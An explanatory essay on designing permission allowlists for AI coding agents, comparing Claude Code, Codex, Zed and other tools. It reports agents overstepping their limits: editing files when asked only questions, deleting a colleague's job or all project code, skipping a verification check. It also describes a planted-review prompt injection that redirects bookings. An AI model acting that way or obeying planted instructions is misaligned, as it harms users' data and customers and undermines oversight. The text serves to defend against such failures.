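Attention seems to fall as prompts multiply, and most prompts almost certainly concern harmless actions. But nobody has shown that attention recovers when the harmless prompts are removed. An experiment could test this by giving one group of developers many harmless prompts and another group few, over several days of work on their own projects, and planting the same dangerous request among both groups' prompts. The request would be blocked from running even if a developer approved it.

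Even if attention does return, the gain would probably be modest, judging by Anthropic's figures. Suppose an agent would produce 1,000 prompts, of which 10 concern harmful actions. A user who sees every prompt and catches 5 per cent of the harmful actions stops 0.5 on average. If an allowlist removes 900 of the prompts, including two for harmful actions, those two run without approval. If the user's catch rate then recovers to 17 per cent, they stop 1.4 of the remaining eight. This user is safer, but an average of 8.6 of the ten harmful actions still go ahead. If the catch rate stays at 5 per cent, the user stops 0.4, slightly fewer than before.

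A careful user can lose more protection when the agent asks less often. Someone who catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions they are asked about would stop eight of the ten if asked about everything, but only 6.4 with the same allowlist, unless their attention also improved. Anthropic similarly concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action by hand.

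The time an allowlist saves is therefore a better justification for it than any improvement in how people read the remaining prompts. It may also be justified because it keeps some users from turning off every check. An action should be on the list because it is likely to do little harm without review.

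## What makes an action routine

A routine action is one that a coding agent takes often and that is unlikely to do much harm if nobody looks at it first. Anyone can count how often an action occurs, but nobody can look up the expected harm of a command before adding it to an allowlist. Five plainer questions can stand in for that figure:

1. Reversibility: does the action change nothing, or can someone undo what it changes?
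2. Containment: do its effects stay inside the project?
3. Secrecy: does it avoid exposing passwords, access tokens and private data?
4. Oversight: does it leave the agent's permissions and any later review intact?
5. Predictability: can someone tell from the tool call what it will do?

An action is a good candidate for a standing permission if the answer to every question is yes, and one clear no is usually enough to keep it off the list. Most of these questions match the groups Anthropic used in March 2026 to sort auto mode's original block rules: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Predictability also matters because Anthropic tells the reviewing model to judge what a command really does, whatever its wording, and a person can do the same only if they can work out the effect.

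### The five tests

Reading a file usually passes the reversibility test because it changes nothing. Claude Code's built-in read-only commands include `ls`, which lists files, and `grep`, which searches them. But a command's name doesn't always show whether it is read-only. `find` looks for files, but with the option `-delete` it also deletes them. Running even a read-only Git command in a different folder can start hooks, which are small programs stored with that folder's repository. Claude Code therefore prompts for approval in both cases in Manual mode.

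An action that changes something can still count as routine if someone can undo it. Ma (2025), in *Safe ways to let your coding agent work autonomously*, is stricter. He lets his agent run commands that only read, but it must ask before running any that modify files, "even if it's technically reversible". He makes an exception for `git add`, which marks changes for the next commit (a recorded version of the project), because he can reverse it. The exception makes more sense than the rule, because creating an empty folder is just as easy to reverse and a prompt before doing so protects very little.

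Undoing an action also requires someone to notice it. Ma once typed "how to archive repo" into Comet, an AI web browser, wanting instructions, and Comet archived one of his repositories. An owner can normally reverse that quickly once they notice it.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If coding agents are similar, leaving irreversible actions off the allowlist would add few approval prompts. The estimate is rough because Claude did the rating and judged each call individually. For example, deleting a backup can look reversible on its own, but the data is lost if a later call deletes the original.

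The containment test requires someone to decide where the project ends. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode trusts the working folder and the remote repositories (shared copies on a server) already in use when the session started. It treats any remote the agent adds during the session as external. The right boundary may be narrower than the folder. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects too.

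An action that changes nothing can still fail the secrecy test if it reveals a secret. For example, the command `ps` lists running programs, but with one option it also prints their environment variables, where developers often keep access tokens. In Manual mode, Claude Code therefore asks before running `ps` with that option. Once a password or token has entered the agent's conversation, it may also end up in a log or a commit, and the only reliable remedy is to replace it.

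The oversight test catches actions that look harmless by the other measures. An edit to the agent's own settings is easy to undo and may stay inside the project, but it can change what the agent may do next. Claude Code protects most of its settings folder, `.claude`, and an allow rule in a settings file cannot pre-approve writes to the protected parts. The oversight test also covers checks that other people rely on. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. Commenting out a test that guards a login page would also fail the oversight test, because although Git keeps the old version, the login goes unchecked until somebody restores it.

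Nobody can answer the other four questions if the action's effect is unpredictable. For example, the command `rm -rf "$DIR"` deletes whichever folder the variable `DIR` names when the command runs. If the conversation does not show the variable's value, auto mode's reviewer blocks the command, and the agent has to write out the folder's path.

### What frequency adds

A permission for a frequent action saves more prompts, but it saves time overall only if the harm it lets through costs less than the prompts. Suppose that a prompt takes *t* seconds to answer and that a share *p* of the runs would do harm. The user would have stopped a share *c* of those, and each harmful run costs *L* seconds to put right. For an action that occurs *n* times, the permission saves

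*n* × (*t* − *p* × *c* × *L*)

seconds, minus the time somebody spends deciding on it. The frequency *n* only multiplies the result in the brackets. If that result is positive, a frequent action repays the decision sooner than a rare one. If it is negative, a frequent action loses more.

For example, suppose each prompt takes ten seconds and lets the user catch half of the harmful runs. If one run of the code formatter in 10,000 does harm and the repair takes an hour, the permission adds 0.18 seconds of expected repair to each run, so it is clearly worth having. If one release to customers in 500 goes wrong and takes two eight-hour days to repair, the permission adds 57.6 seconds to each release. At twelve releases a day, it saves two minutes of prompts but adds about eleven and a half minutes of expected repair, a net loss of about nine and a half minutes a day.

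These figures are invented, and real ones are rarely available. Some losses, such as the leak of customers' records, cannot sensibly be measured in seconds. The five tests are useful because they limit the possible harm without requiring anyone to estimate it.

Claude Code's built-in command `/fewer-permission-prompts` filters calls for safety before ranking them by frequency. Masaoka (2026), in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, explains that it scans up to 50 recent sessions and keeps only read-only calls. It also drops calls that already need no approval or could run arbitrary code. It then ranks the rest and proposes up to 20 that occurred at least three times.

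Masaoka's history contained 565 shell calls and 52 calls to external tools. The command added four permissions, all for tools that look up documentation. The frequent shell commands either were already exempt, like `grep`, or failed the filter, like `python3` and `rm`.

Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. One of their interviewees "stopped caring" once the requests started to look alike.

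### Hard cases

An agent's permission to run tests it has just written depends on how predictable they are. Ma auto-approves `pytest`, a common test program for Python, because he regards test runs as read-only. Many are, but tests are ordinary code, and a test's cleanup code can delete the wrong folder. According to JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist*, the company's coding agent Junie needs approval to run tests.

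Asking the user to approve a test run helps little, because the approval prompt does not show the test file. In a sandbox that also blocks the network, a standing permission to run tests seems reasonable, even though what the tests will do remains unpredictable.

Installing a declared package is also more predictable than installing a new one. Either may run code during installation, but somebody has usually chosen the declared package already. Auto mode therefore allows packages that appear in the project's manifest (its list of required packages) or its lock file (the exact versions). A sample configuration for Junie requires approval for `npm install` but not for `npm test`. Zed's *Tool Permissions*, written for users of the code editor, gives a sample rule that allows both commands and doesn't distinguish between declared and new packages. An agent under that rule could install any package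 in npm's public collection, including a malicious one whose name resembles that of the intended package.

The distinction is weaker if the agent may edit the manifest, because it can then declare a package and install it. A better condition would require the package to be in the manifest before the session began.

Reading a file of credentials can pass every test except secrecy. Many projects keep access tokens in a `.env` file inside the project folder, and reading it changes nothing. The secrecy test should decide this case because the other tests don't cover the danger. The user can often avoid the problem because the project's own program can load the file when it runs, without the agent reading it.

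Fetching a web page carries two risks. The address the agent requests might contain private data, so whether to allow the request depends on what it would reveal. The page might also contain planted instructions, which make the agent's next actions less predictable. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes separate decisions in the code editor Visual Studio Code about which addresses the agent may request and which responses may enter the conversation. Ma lets his agents search the web without asking and watches the output for signs of planted instructions. He considers the risk manageable for coding but is more cautious with agents that have broader access. A standing permission for one trusted documentation site is easier to justify than one for the whole web.

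Whether an agent can reverse a file deletion depends on whether Git tracks the file. Git can restore a tracked file as it was in the last commit, but it has no copy of an untracked one. Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode allows the deletion command `rm` on ordinary files in the working folder, whether or not Git tracks them. In auto mode, before a command such as `rm -rf`, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the reviewer whether there is untracked or uncommitted work.

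Discarding uncommitted work also fails the reversibility test, because those changes can't be recovered from the commit history. `git reset --hard` returns tracked files to the last commit and discards all changes made to them since. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, the guide to its coding agent Vibe, tells users to commit before a risky run so that they can use this command for an instant rollback. Without that commit, the command can remove the user's own work along with the agent's mistakes. Auto mode blocks it by default, on the assumption that the user has uncommitted work.

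A list of routine actions can easily include some that cannot be undone. The blog post *Stop asking me* (2026) recommends a configuration that allows all shell commands except three, which would delete the whole disk or the home folder. It argues that everything else is recoverable, reviewable in Git or confined to a development environment. But the configuration also allows `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work that Git generally cannot recover. The agent could also send an access token to a stranger's server, which version control cannot undo.

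Whether pushing to a working branch is routine depends mainly on whether the changes stay contained. If they go to the project's usual server, they leave the computer but stay within the project, and colleagues can ignore or delete the branch. However, some projects automatically publish whatever arrives on a particular branch, so a push there reaches customers. For a public repository, it depends on whether the changes contain anything secret, because anyone can copy them before the owner removes them.

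Anthropic has become more permissive about pushes. In March 2026, auto mode allowed pushes to the session's working branch but blocked direct pushes to the main branch. It now allows pushes to any branch of the repository, except that the reviewer separately evaluates pushes to branches whose names suggest publishing, such as `production`. The reviewer still checks the content and blocks secrets from being pushed to a repository known to be public. It does not block a push just because the repository might be public. That default is lenient, given how hard it is to take back a leaked file.

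### Three default lists

Claude Code, Junie and Vibe treat different actions as routine. The table compares Claude Code's auto mode, Junie with its "brave mode" off, and Vibe's default setting, which approves file edits but asks before running shell commands outside a short read-only list.

| Action | Claude Code, auto mode | Junie | Vibe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | runs | runs | runs |
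| Edit a build script such as `pom.xml` | runs | asks | runs |
| Run the tests | a second model reviews it | asks | asks |
| Read a file of secrets such as `.env` | runs | asks | asks |
| Read a file outside the project | asks the first time | asks | asks |

The entry for source files in Junie is an inference. JetBrains mentions only protected files among the edits that need approval, which implies that other edits don't need it, although one of its sample rules explicitly allows edits in a source folder.

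Anthropic allows edits inside the project because the user can review them in version control. This assumes that the project uses Git and that the user reads the changes. It also assumes that nothing runs the edited file before the user reads the changes, which is probably the weakest assumption. Claude Code partly addresses this with a list of protected files, many of which other programs run or apply automatically. Examples include `.bashrc`, which runs when a terminal opens, and `.husky`, a folder of Git hooks. In auto mode, the second model reviews any edit to a protected file, even if an allow rule covers it.

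Junie protects more of the project by asking before it changes build scripts, hidden files and configuration files, presumably because build tools run whatever is in their scripts. This assumes that ordinary source code is safer to edit. Source code also runs eventually, but Junie normally asks before the command that runs it, though an allow rule for tests would remove that prompt.

Vibe requires approval before reading or editing `.env` and `.envrc` files, even if the user has set the file tool to "always", unless the path is on that tool's allowlist. This protects secrets only in files with those names, so it doesn't cover an access token pasted into `config.json`.

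Anthropic's default for `.env` is based on a different assumption, that the agent needs credentials for its work and the danger is in where it sends them. Auto mode allows the agent to read the file and send each credential to the service it belongs to, but blocks sending sensitive data elsewhere. This is practical for an agent that has to test a payment service, but it relies heavily on the second model to detect a wrong destination.

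### What developers say they would allow

Many developers would not accept that default, judging by the study Salerno and colleagues published in October 2026. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 to see whether a wider group recognised the same patterns. Eight respondents had not noticed agents asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about it. The table shows how they compared different requests.

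| Request | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | more willing to allow | 98.1% |
| Access with clear limits | more willing to allow | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | less willing to allow | 69.2% |
| An action that does not fit the task | less willing to allow | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | would never allow | 61.7% |
| Root access (full control of the computer) | would never allow | 56.1% |
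| Deleting files | would never allow | 23.4% |

These answers fit the tests for reversibility, containment and secrecy quite well. They also suggest that "read-only" is too broad a category. Of the 107 respondents, 105 were more willing to allow read-only access and 66 would never allow access to sensitive data, so at least 64 gave both answers. They would presumably object to an allowlist that let the agent read every file in the project.

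The 98.1 per cent figure reflects only that respondents said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. They may still want a prompt before granting it.

The sample also limits what the percentages can show. Salerno and colleagues found participants through professional contacts, social media and online communities such as Reddit, and asked interviewees to pass the survey on. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, and just over half of the survey respondents in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to volunteer.

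Survey respondents reported their own behavior by choosing from answers drawn from the interviews. In Yan's experiment, participants often approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take on its own, so people may approve more in practice than the survey suggests.

### Can a fixed list be right?

About two thirds of the respondents were less willing to allow an action that did not fit the task. This suggests a serious objection to allowlists, because a fixed list takes no account of the task. The interviewees also judged the same permission differently depending on its scope and the environment. Salerno and colleagues give the example of deletion, which matters much less when the user can easily restore what the agent deleted. If risk depends so heavily on context, any fixed list will sometimes allow a harmful action and often delay a harmless one.

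One reply is to write the context into the category. "Deleting files" is too broad, but "deleting files that the agent created in this session" includes the most important fact. Anthropic does this throughout auto mode's rules. The agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but by default it may not delete other people's. It may not replace the latest commit unless it created that commit during the session. In a shared temporary folder, the reviewer blocks deletions that select files by wildcard or age, since these could include another program's files.

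Such conditions work well when they concern something a program can check, such as whether Git has a copy of a file. An ordinary allow rule matches only the text of a command, so Anthropic gives most of these conditions to auto mode's reviewing model, which can misjudge them.

The number of conditions also grows over time. Auto mode had "more than twenty" block rules in March 2026, and the current documentation lists about 45 kinds of action that it blocks by default. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but the list has clearly become longer and more detailed. A programmer writing an allowlist by hand is unlikely to manage that many conditions, so a personal list has to be simpler and more cautious.

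Some of the context can't be written down in advance, such as whether colleagues are using a particular database. Actions that depend on such context are better left off the list so that a person or a reviewing model can consider each one.

Careful people will disagree about which actions are doubtful, but this objection is considerably weaker because an allowlist does not have to classify every action correctly. Most doubtful actions can be left off, since omitting a harmless action only means the user answers another prompt, whereas including a harmful one may cause the user to lose data.

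The environment can also affect which actions are sensible to pre-approve. Mistral tells people to use Vibe's most permissive setting only in disposable environments, and never on a machine that holds cloud credentials or can reach production systems.

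## How a rule identifies the actions it covers

The program compares each tool call with the patterns in its rules, without assessing what the command is for. Someone who has decided that "read-only repository commands" are routine therefore has to write a rule whose pattern matches those commands and no others.

A sample rule in Zed's documentation allows any command starting with `git status`, `git log`, `git diff` or `git branch`. The first three normally just display information. On its own, `git branch` lists the project's branches, but `git branch -D old-login` deletes one. The rule allows both commands because both start with `git branch`.

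### Matching a command

Programs match actions to rules in several ways, and each can cover too many actions or too few. In the table, `Bash`, `Edit` and `WebFetch` are Claude Code's tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages.

| Match by | Example | Covers | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact command | `Bash(npm test)` in Claude Code | that command only | `npm test dates` |
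| Command prefix | `["gh", "pr", "view"]` in Codex | the command with anything after it | the same command with an option before `view` |
| Regular expression | `^git\s+branch$` in Zed | `git branch`, however many spaces it contains | `git branch --all`, which also just lists branches |
| File path | `Edit(src/**)` in Claude Code | every file under the `src` folder | a `src` folder inside another folder |
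| Network domain | `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` in Claude Code | every page on that site | `api.example.com` |

An exact rule is the easiest to understand, but it produces prompts for harmless variations. A prefix rule avoids most of these prompts by accepting anything after the prefix, so it can also allow a command that deletes a branch.

Small differences in spelling can greatly change what a prefix rule covers. In Claude Code, `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls`, which lists files. Without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. The position of the asterisk matters even more. `Bash(git log *)` allows only `git log`, whereas `Bash(git * main)` allows any Git command that ends in "main", including one that pushes changes to the main branch. Claude Code warns the user at startup about such an allow rule.

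Zed uses regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. In the table's example, `^` marks the start of the command, `\s+` means one or more spaces, and `$` marks the end. Because nothing may follow `branch`, the rule lets the agent list branches but not delete them. Without `^` and `$`, an expression matches anywhere in the text. One of Zed's samples blocks edits to any path containing `.env`. This protects the `.env` file, which holds secrets, but also blocks `.env.example`, which many projects use to show which settings are needed without including the real values.

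If an allow rule fails to match a harmless command, the user usually just answers another prompt, but if a deny rule fails to match a harmful command, the program falls back on its other settings, which may allow it. Text matching can be defeated, so it cannot replace a sandbox.

### Files, websites and outside tools

Claude Code applies some path patterns more broadly when they restrict the agent than when they give it permission. As an allow rule, `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder directly inside the current folder. As a deny rule, it covers every folder called `src` at any depth below the current folder. Claude Code treats symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, similarly. An allow rule must match both the link and the file it points to, but a deny rule applies if it matches either. An ambiguous pattern is therefore more likely to cause an unwanted prompt than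 to allow an unwanted edit.

A file's name may also be a poor guide to what it does. One of Zed's sample rules allows edits to any file ending in `.md`, `.txt` or `.json`. Those sound like documents and data, but in a JavaScript project, `package.json` contains the commands that `npm test` runs. If the user also adopts Zed's sample rule for `npm test`, the agent can change one of those commands and then run it without asking.

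Domain rules are simpler. In both Claude Code and Codex, `example.com` covers only that host, while `*.example.com` covers its subdomains but not the host itself. Codex also accepts `**.example.com`, which covers the host and its subdomains. The configuration OpenAI published for its own staff allows OpenAI's subdomains and a Microsoft login service, blocks a site for sharing text publicly, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

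A domain rule applies equally to every page on a site, which is a problem for sites where anyone can publish. Zed's samples allow the agent to fetch from GitHub, so they also let it fetch pages written by strangers, which may contain planted instructions.

Many agents can also use tools from other services, such as Slack or a web browser, through a standard called MCP. A rule for these tools usually matches the tool's name. *Stop asking me* recommends pre-approving tools that read data and requiring a prompt for those that write it. For Slack, it lists the reading tools one by one. For Playwright, which controls a browser, it allows every tool with a single asterisk, which seems to conflict with its own advice because these tools can also click buttons and fill in forms.

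### Codex's rule format

Codex compares a command word by word, which avoids the confusion between `ls` and `lsof`. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, which warns that the format is experimental, Codex starts by treating the command as a list of arguments. For example, `gh pr view 42 --comments`, which displays a pull request on GitHub and the comments on it, becomes:

`["gh", "pr", "view", "42", "--comments"]`

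The rule's `pattern` is also a list, and Codex compares the two lists from the beginning. The pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches because the first three arguments are the same. A position in the pattern can hold several alternatives, so `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]` covers both viewing one pull request and listing them all. The order has to be exact, so if the agent puts an option between `pr` and `view`, the rule doesn't match, even though the command does the same thing.

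A rule's `decision` can be `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. If the rule doesn't set one, Codex uses `allow`, so someone who forgets that line grants permission by accident.

In Codex, an `allow` rule lets a command run outside the sandbox as well as without a prompt. Allowing `npm test` could therefore make the user less safe without saving many prompts, because the tests would usually run inside the sandbox without a prompt anyway. Allow rules are more useful for commands that can't work inside the sandbox, such as `gh pr view`, which needs the network.

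A rule can also include a `justification` and two lists of test examples. `match` contains commands the rule should cover, and `not_match` contains commands it should not. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file, so it can catch a mistaken pattern before the rule takes effect, but only if the rule's author thought to test for that mistake.

If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision: `forbidden` overrides `prompt`, and `prompt` overrides `allow`. The rules' order in the file and their specificity don't matter. A user can allow a broad group of commands and require a prompt for a few of them, but cannot forbid a broad group and allow a few exceptions. According to *codex-execpolicy*, the rule engine's guide, the engine gives no decision if no rule matches. The sandbox and the approval policy then determine what happens.

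### A small rule file

The following file allows the agent to view pull requests, makes it ask before pushing, and forbids `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work.

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
    justification = "Displays pull requests and changes nothing.",
    match = ["gh pr view 42", "gh pr list"],
    not_match = ["gh pr merge 42"],
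)

prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
    justification = "Someone should check what leaves this computer.",
    match = ["git push origin fix-dates"],
)

prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "reset", "--hard"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Discards uncommitted work. Use git stash instead.",
    match = ["git reset --hard HEAD"],
    not_match = ["git reset dates.js"],
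)
```

All three rules cover commands that normally need to leave the `workspace-write` sandbox. Viewing pull requests and pushing need network access, and a reset writes to the protected `.git` folder. Suppose Codex uses this sandbox and asks for approval when a command needs to leave it, and the agent makes three requests.

1. The agent requests `gh pr view 42 --comments`. The first three arguments match the rule for pull requests, and no other rule matches. Codex runs the command outside the sandbox without asking.
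2. The agent requests `gh pr list && git push origin fix-dates`, which lists the pull requests and, if that works, pushes a branch. Codex splits this into two commands. The rules allow the listing but require a prompt for the push, so Codex applies the stricter decision and asks about the whole request. If the user refuses, neither command runs.
3. The agent requests `git reset --hard`. Codex blocks it without asking. The rejection message may include the justification, in which case the agent learns that it can use `git stash`, which sets the changes aside so that the user can get them back.

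A request for `npm test` would match none of these rules and would run inside the sandbox.

The test examples help the author avoid making a pattern too broad. If the author had shortened the pattern for viewing pull requests to `["gh", "pr"]`, the rule would also have allowed the agent to merge them. But `gh pr merge 42` is in the `not_match` list, so the check would fail when Codex loaded the file. Users can also test a file with `codex execpolicy check`, which shows the decision for a given command and the rules that matched. Zed has a similar checker in its settings, but users have to remember to try the right examples.

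### Commands joined together

Agents often join several commands on one line, and a program that checked only the beginning of the line would also allow any commands that followed a permitted one. Codex, Zed and Claude Code all split such lines and check each part, but they differ in how much they try to interpret.

Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line consists of plain words and simple connectors such as `&&`. If the line includes anything else, such as a loop, a variable, or an instruction to save the output in a file, Codex treats the whole line as a single command. For example, the sample file allows `gh pr list`, but that permission doesn't cover `gh pr list > open.txt`, which saves the list of pull requests in a file. The user would probably get a prompt for that line.

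Claude Code would check the command and the file in the same request separately. A rule for `gh pr list` covers the command, and Claude Code checks `open.txt` against the file rules as if the agent were editing it directly. It also ignores certain harmless additions at the start of a command. For instance, a rule for `npm test` covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after 30 seconds. A line can run without a prompt only if every part of it qualifies, but an ask or deny rule applies if it matches any part, even one inside a loop.

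Zed checks each part of a joined command against the user's patterns. It also has built-in rules against deleting a few critical folders, such as the user's home folder. It checks both the whole line and each part against these rules, and no setting can override them. Zed then applies the user's deny rules, followed by the rules that require confirmation and then the allow rules. If nothing matches, it uses the default for that tool, or the general default if the tool has none.

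Claude Code's approach should produce fewer unnecessary prompts than Codex's, but it relies on the program correctly parsing more of the shell's complicated language. Codex's approach is easier to predict. Its extra prompts are also less of a burden than they would be in Claude Code's Manual mode, because Codex's sandbox lets most commands run without matching any rule.

### Rules that allow more than their authors meant

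A developer who wants the agent to run the project's Python scripts might write the rule `Bash(python:*)`, in which `:*` means the same as a space and an asterisk at the end. This rule lets the agent run any program, not just the project's scripts, because the agent can write its own Python program, which can delete files, send data over the network or start any other program on the computer. A similar rule in Codex would be worse, because the program would also run outside the sandbox.

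A rule for a command that runs other commands can allow more than intended. Anthropic gives the example of `devbox run`, which runs a command in a prepared development environment. A rule that allows `devbox run` with anything after it also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which attempts to delete the current folder. Anthropic recommends writing a separate rule for each command the agent needs to run this way, such as `devbox run npm test`.

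A rule that allows only read commands can still be too broad. OpenAI's published rules allow `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which are useful for finding faults in programs running on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together. But `kubectl get` can also display passwords stored in the cluster if the developer's account has access to them, so the rule may fail the secrecy test even though it passes the reversibility test. Restricting the account's access would solve this better than a longer list of patterns.

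Broad rules are common. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule. The share of these users with a rule that allowed almost anything was 48 per cent if Anthropic's figures for unrestricted rules (5 per cent) and interpreter rules (43 per cent) refer to people with a rule, or about 97 per cent if they refer to all active users. Even the lower figure suggests that broad rules are a normal result of asking people to write their own.

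Some of these users probably knew what they were allowing. *Stop asking me* acknowledges that its rule for all shell commands also covers releases to production. It relies on Claude Code not to make a release unless asked, which offers no protection if the agent misunderstands a request. Other users may not have known how much a rule for `python` permits. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

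Product design can also make broad permissions easy to grant. A Zed prompt can offer "Always for" the whole tool next to "Always for" a particular pattern. For a shell command, choosing the whole tool makes "allow" the default for every command in the terminal. By contrast, since a February 2026 code change, *chore(core) Restrict model-suggested rules*, Codex no longer suggests a rule that covers every `python`, `bash` or `git` command, though users can still write one by hand.

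Auto mode ignores some pre-approval rules so that they cannot bypass the model that reviews actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, these include rules that allow every shell command, wildcard rules for interpreters, rules for package managers' `run` commands (which start scripts defined by the project), and rules that let the agent start other agents without review.

Because these rules return when the user leaves auto mode, switching to Manual mode can let some commands run unreviewed. Suppose a user with a rule for all Python commands switches to Manual mode before a delicate job, intending to check each action. The old rule applies again, so Python commands that the second model would have reviewed in auto mode now run with no review and no prompt. Anyone who switches modes to be more careful can catch this by checking the allowlist first.

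### Where rules are stored and who can override them

The same pattern can affect one person or a whole company, depending on where it is stored. In the table, `~` stands for the user's home folder.

| Who the rules apply to | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| One user, in every project | `~/.claude/settings.json` | files in `~/.codex/rules/` |
| Everyone who works on a project | `.claude/settings.json` in the project | files in the project's `.codex/rules/` |
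| Everyone in an organisation | managed settings | `requirements.toml` |

Claude Code also has a file for one user's rules in a single repository, `.claude/settings.local.json`, where it saves the answer "don't ask again" for a shell command. Codex saves such answers in the user's own rules folder, so a permission granted in one project applies to the others. Claude Code's choice is safer because a command that is harmless in a practice project may be risky in one that serves customers.

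Moving a rule from one settings file to another can change what it covers, because Claude Code starts a path like `/secrets/**` from a folder associated with the settings file, not from the top of the disk. In a project's settings, a rule that denies reading `/secrets/**` protects the project's `secrets` folder. If the rule is moved to the user's personal settings, it protects `~/.claude/secrets` instead.

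According to OpenAI, Codex can load rules from the current folder, the folders above it in the repository, the user's home folder and the computer's system folder. It loads a project's rules only if the user trusts the project, as Claude Code does with a project's allow rules. The strictest matching rule applies no matter where it is stored, so a project can add restrictions to a user's rules but cannot remove any.

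Administrators can set rules that users cannot override. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that Codex's administrator command rules, set in `requirements.toml`, can only require a prompt or forbid a command, never allow one. Codex combines them with users' ordinary rules. One of OpenAI's examples requires approval whenever the agent starts a shell such as `bash` directly. Claude Code's managed settings can also include allow rules, but a user's own deny rule still blocks the action. In both products, individuals can be stricter than their organisation but not more lenient.

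Codex can download an organisation's requirements from OpenAI's servers, but if the download fails and the computer has no valid saved copy, Codex starts without them. An organisation that needs the requirements to apply even when the network fails can instead install the requirements file on each computer.

Claude Code makes an exception for mods, which are add-ons that can take part in permission decisions. Anthropic says that a mod can approve an action the user's deny rule forbids if the computer has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. A mod can therefore override any rule the user has written, so installing one deserves at least as much care as adding an allow rule.

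## What can go wrong within the permitted actions

Even when a rule permits exactly the actions its author intended, one of those actions can still do harm. Residual risk is the harm still expected with the rules, the sandbox and any review in place. It depends on how often harmful actions get through and how much harm each one does.

Suppose an agent destroys a day's unsaved work once in every 1,000 tasks. An eight-hour loss at that rate averages about 29 seconds per task. If the computer copies the files every hour, the user loses at most an hour's work each time, or an average of 3.6 seconds per task. The copies reduce the residual risk to about an eighth, even though the agent makes the mistake just as often.

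### Permitted but not requested

An agent can stay within its permission and still do things the user didn't request. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who had asked an agent to change one project. The agent changed others as well, which its permission allowed because it covered the whole workspace regardless of the task. Another interviewee gave an agent full permission and found that it sometimes created extra files and changed the README, the document that introduces a project. Both accounts rely on memory, so they show that this happens but not how often.

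A narrower permission would have helped the first person more than the second. An agent that can write to only one project's folder cannot change other projects, but it can usually still change the README, because that sits in the same folder as the code the agent has to edit.

An agent can also change files when the user hasn't asked for any changes. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real Claude Code sessions and cut each one off partway. A different model continued the work, while another played the user and made up the results of the continuing model's tool calls. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only questions, such as "why is this slow?". The three models they tested changed files anyway in 6, 15 and 31 of the 100 sessions. In one session, the user asked how feasible a change was, and the model replied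 that it had already made the change.

Some of these edits were minor. A person rechecked ten of the verdicts and disagreed with three, all cases where the model had changed only comments or documents. But a user who asks a question probably expects an answer, and a standing permission for edits would let all of these changes through without an approval prompt.

Stating the limits in the request may help an agent stay within them. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code 76 harmless tasks, each with and without a statement of what the agent was authorised to do. Depending on the model, Claude Code went beyond the task in 0 to 4 per cent of runs with the statement and 16 to 21 per cent without it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because for one model it shrank from 17 percentage points to under 3 when the researchers also varied other features of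 the tasks.

A written limit is also easier for an agent to break than a rule that the program enforces. In 56 of the 290 reports collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, the program had dropped the instruction when it shortened the conversation.

### When every step is permitted

An agent can take the right kind of action on the wrong target. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of shared computers. The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. A rule that allows the agent to cancel jobs would permit this because it doesn't check who owns the job. A reviewer that considers the user's intent has a better chance of stopping the mistake.

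Harmless steps can also add up to a loss. One of the 290 reports describes how Anthropic's Cowork agent copied a set of legal documents and then deleted the originals. The files on the computer were empty placeholders for documents kept in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty too, and the deletion destroyed 110 documents. A person who approved each step separately could easily have missed the problem, because copying a file and then deleting the original is a normal way to move it. Opening one of the copies before deleting anything would have shown that it was empty.

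Planted instructions can also cause harm through permitted actions. Suppose a restaurant owner lets an agent edit the restaurant's website and asks it to add some recent customer reviews. One review tells any AI system reading it to change the telephone number for bookings. If the agent obeys, it makes a routine edit, and customers who call to book reach a stranger. The owner permitted edits assuming that only they would give the instructions. A sandbox would not prevent this, since the agent needs to write to those pages to do its job.

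Planted instructions played a part in 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model took a wrong action without any attacker, including 50 where it understood the task but went beyond it. In one, a user asked the agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code.

### What the 290 reports contain

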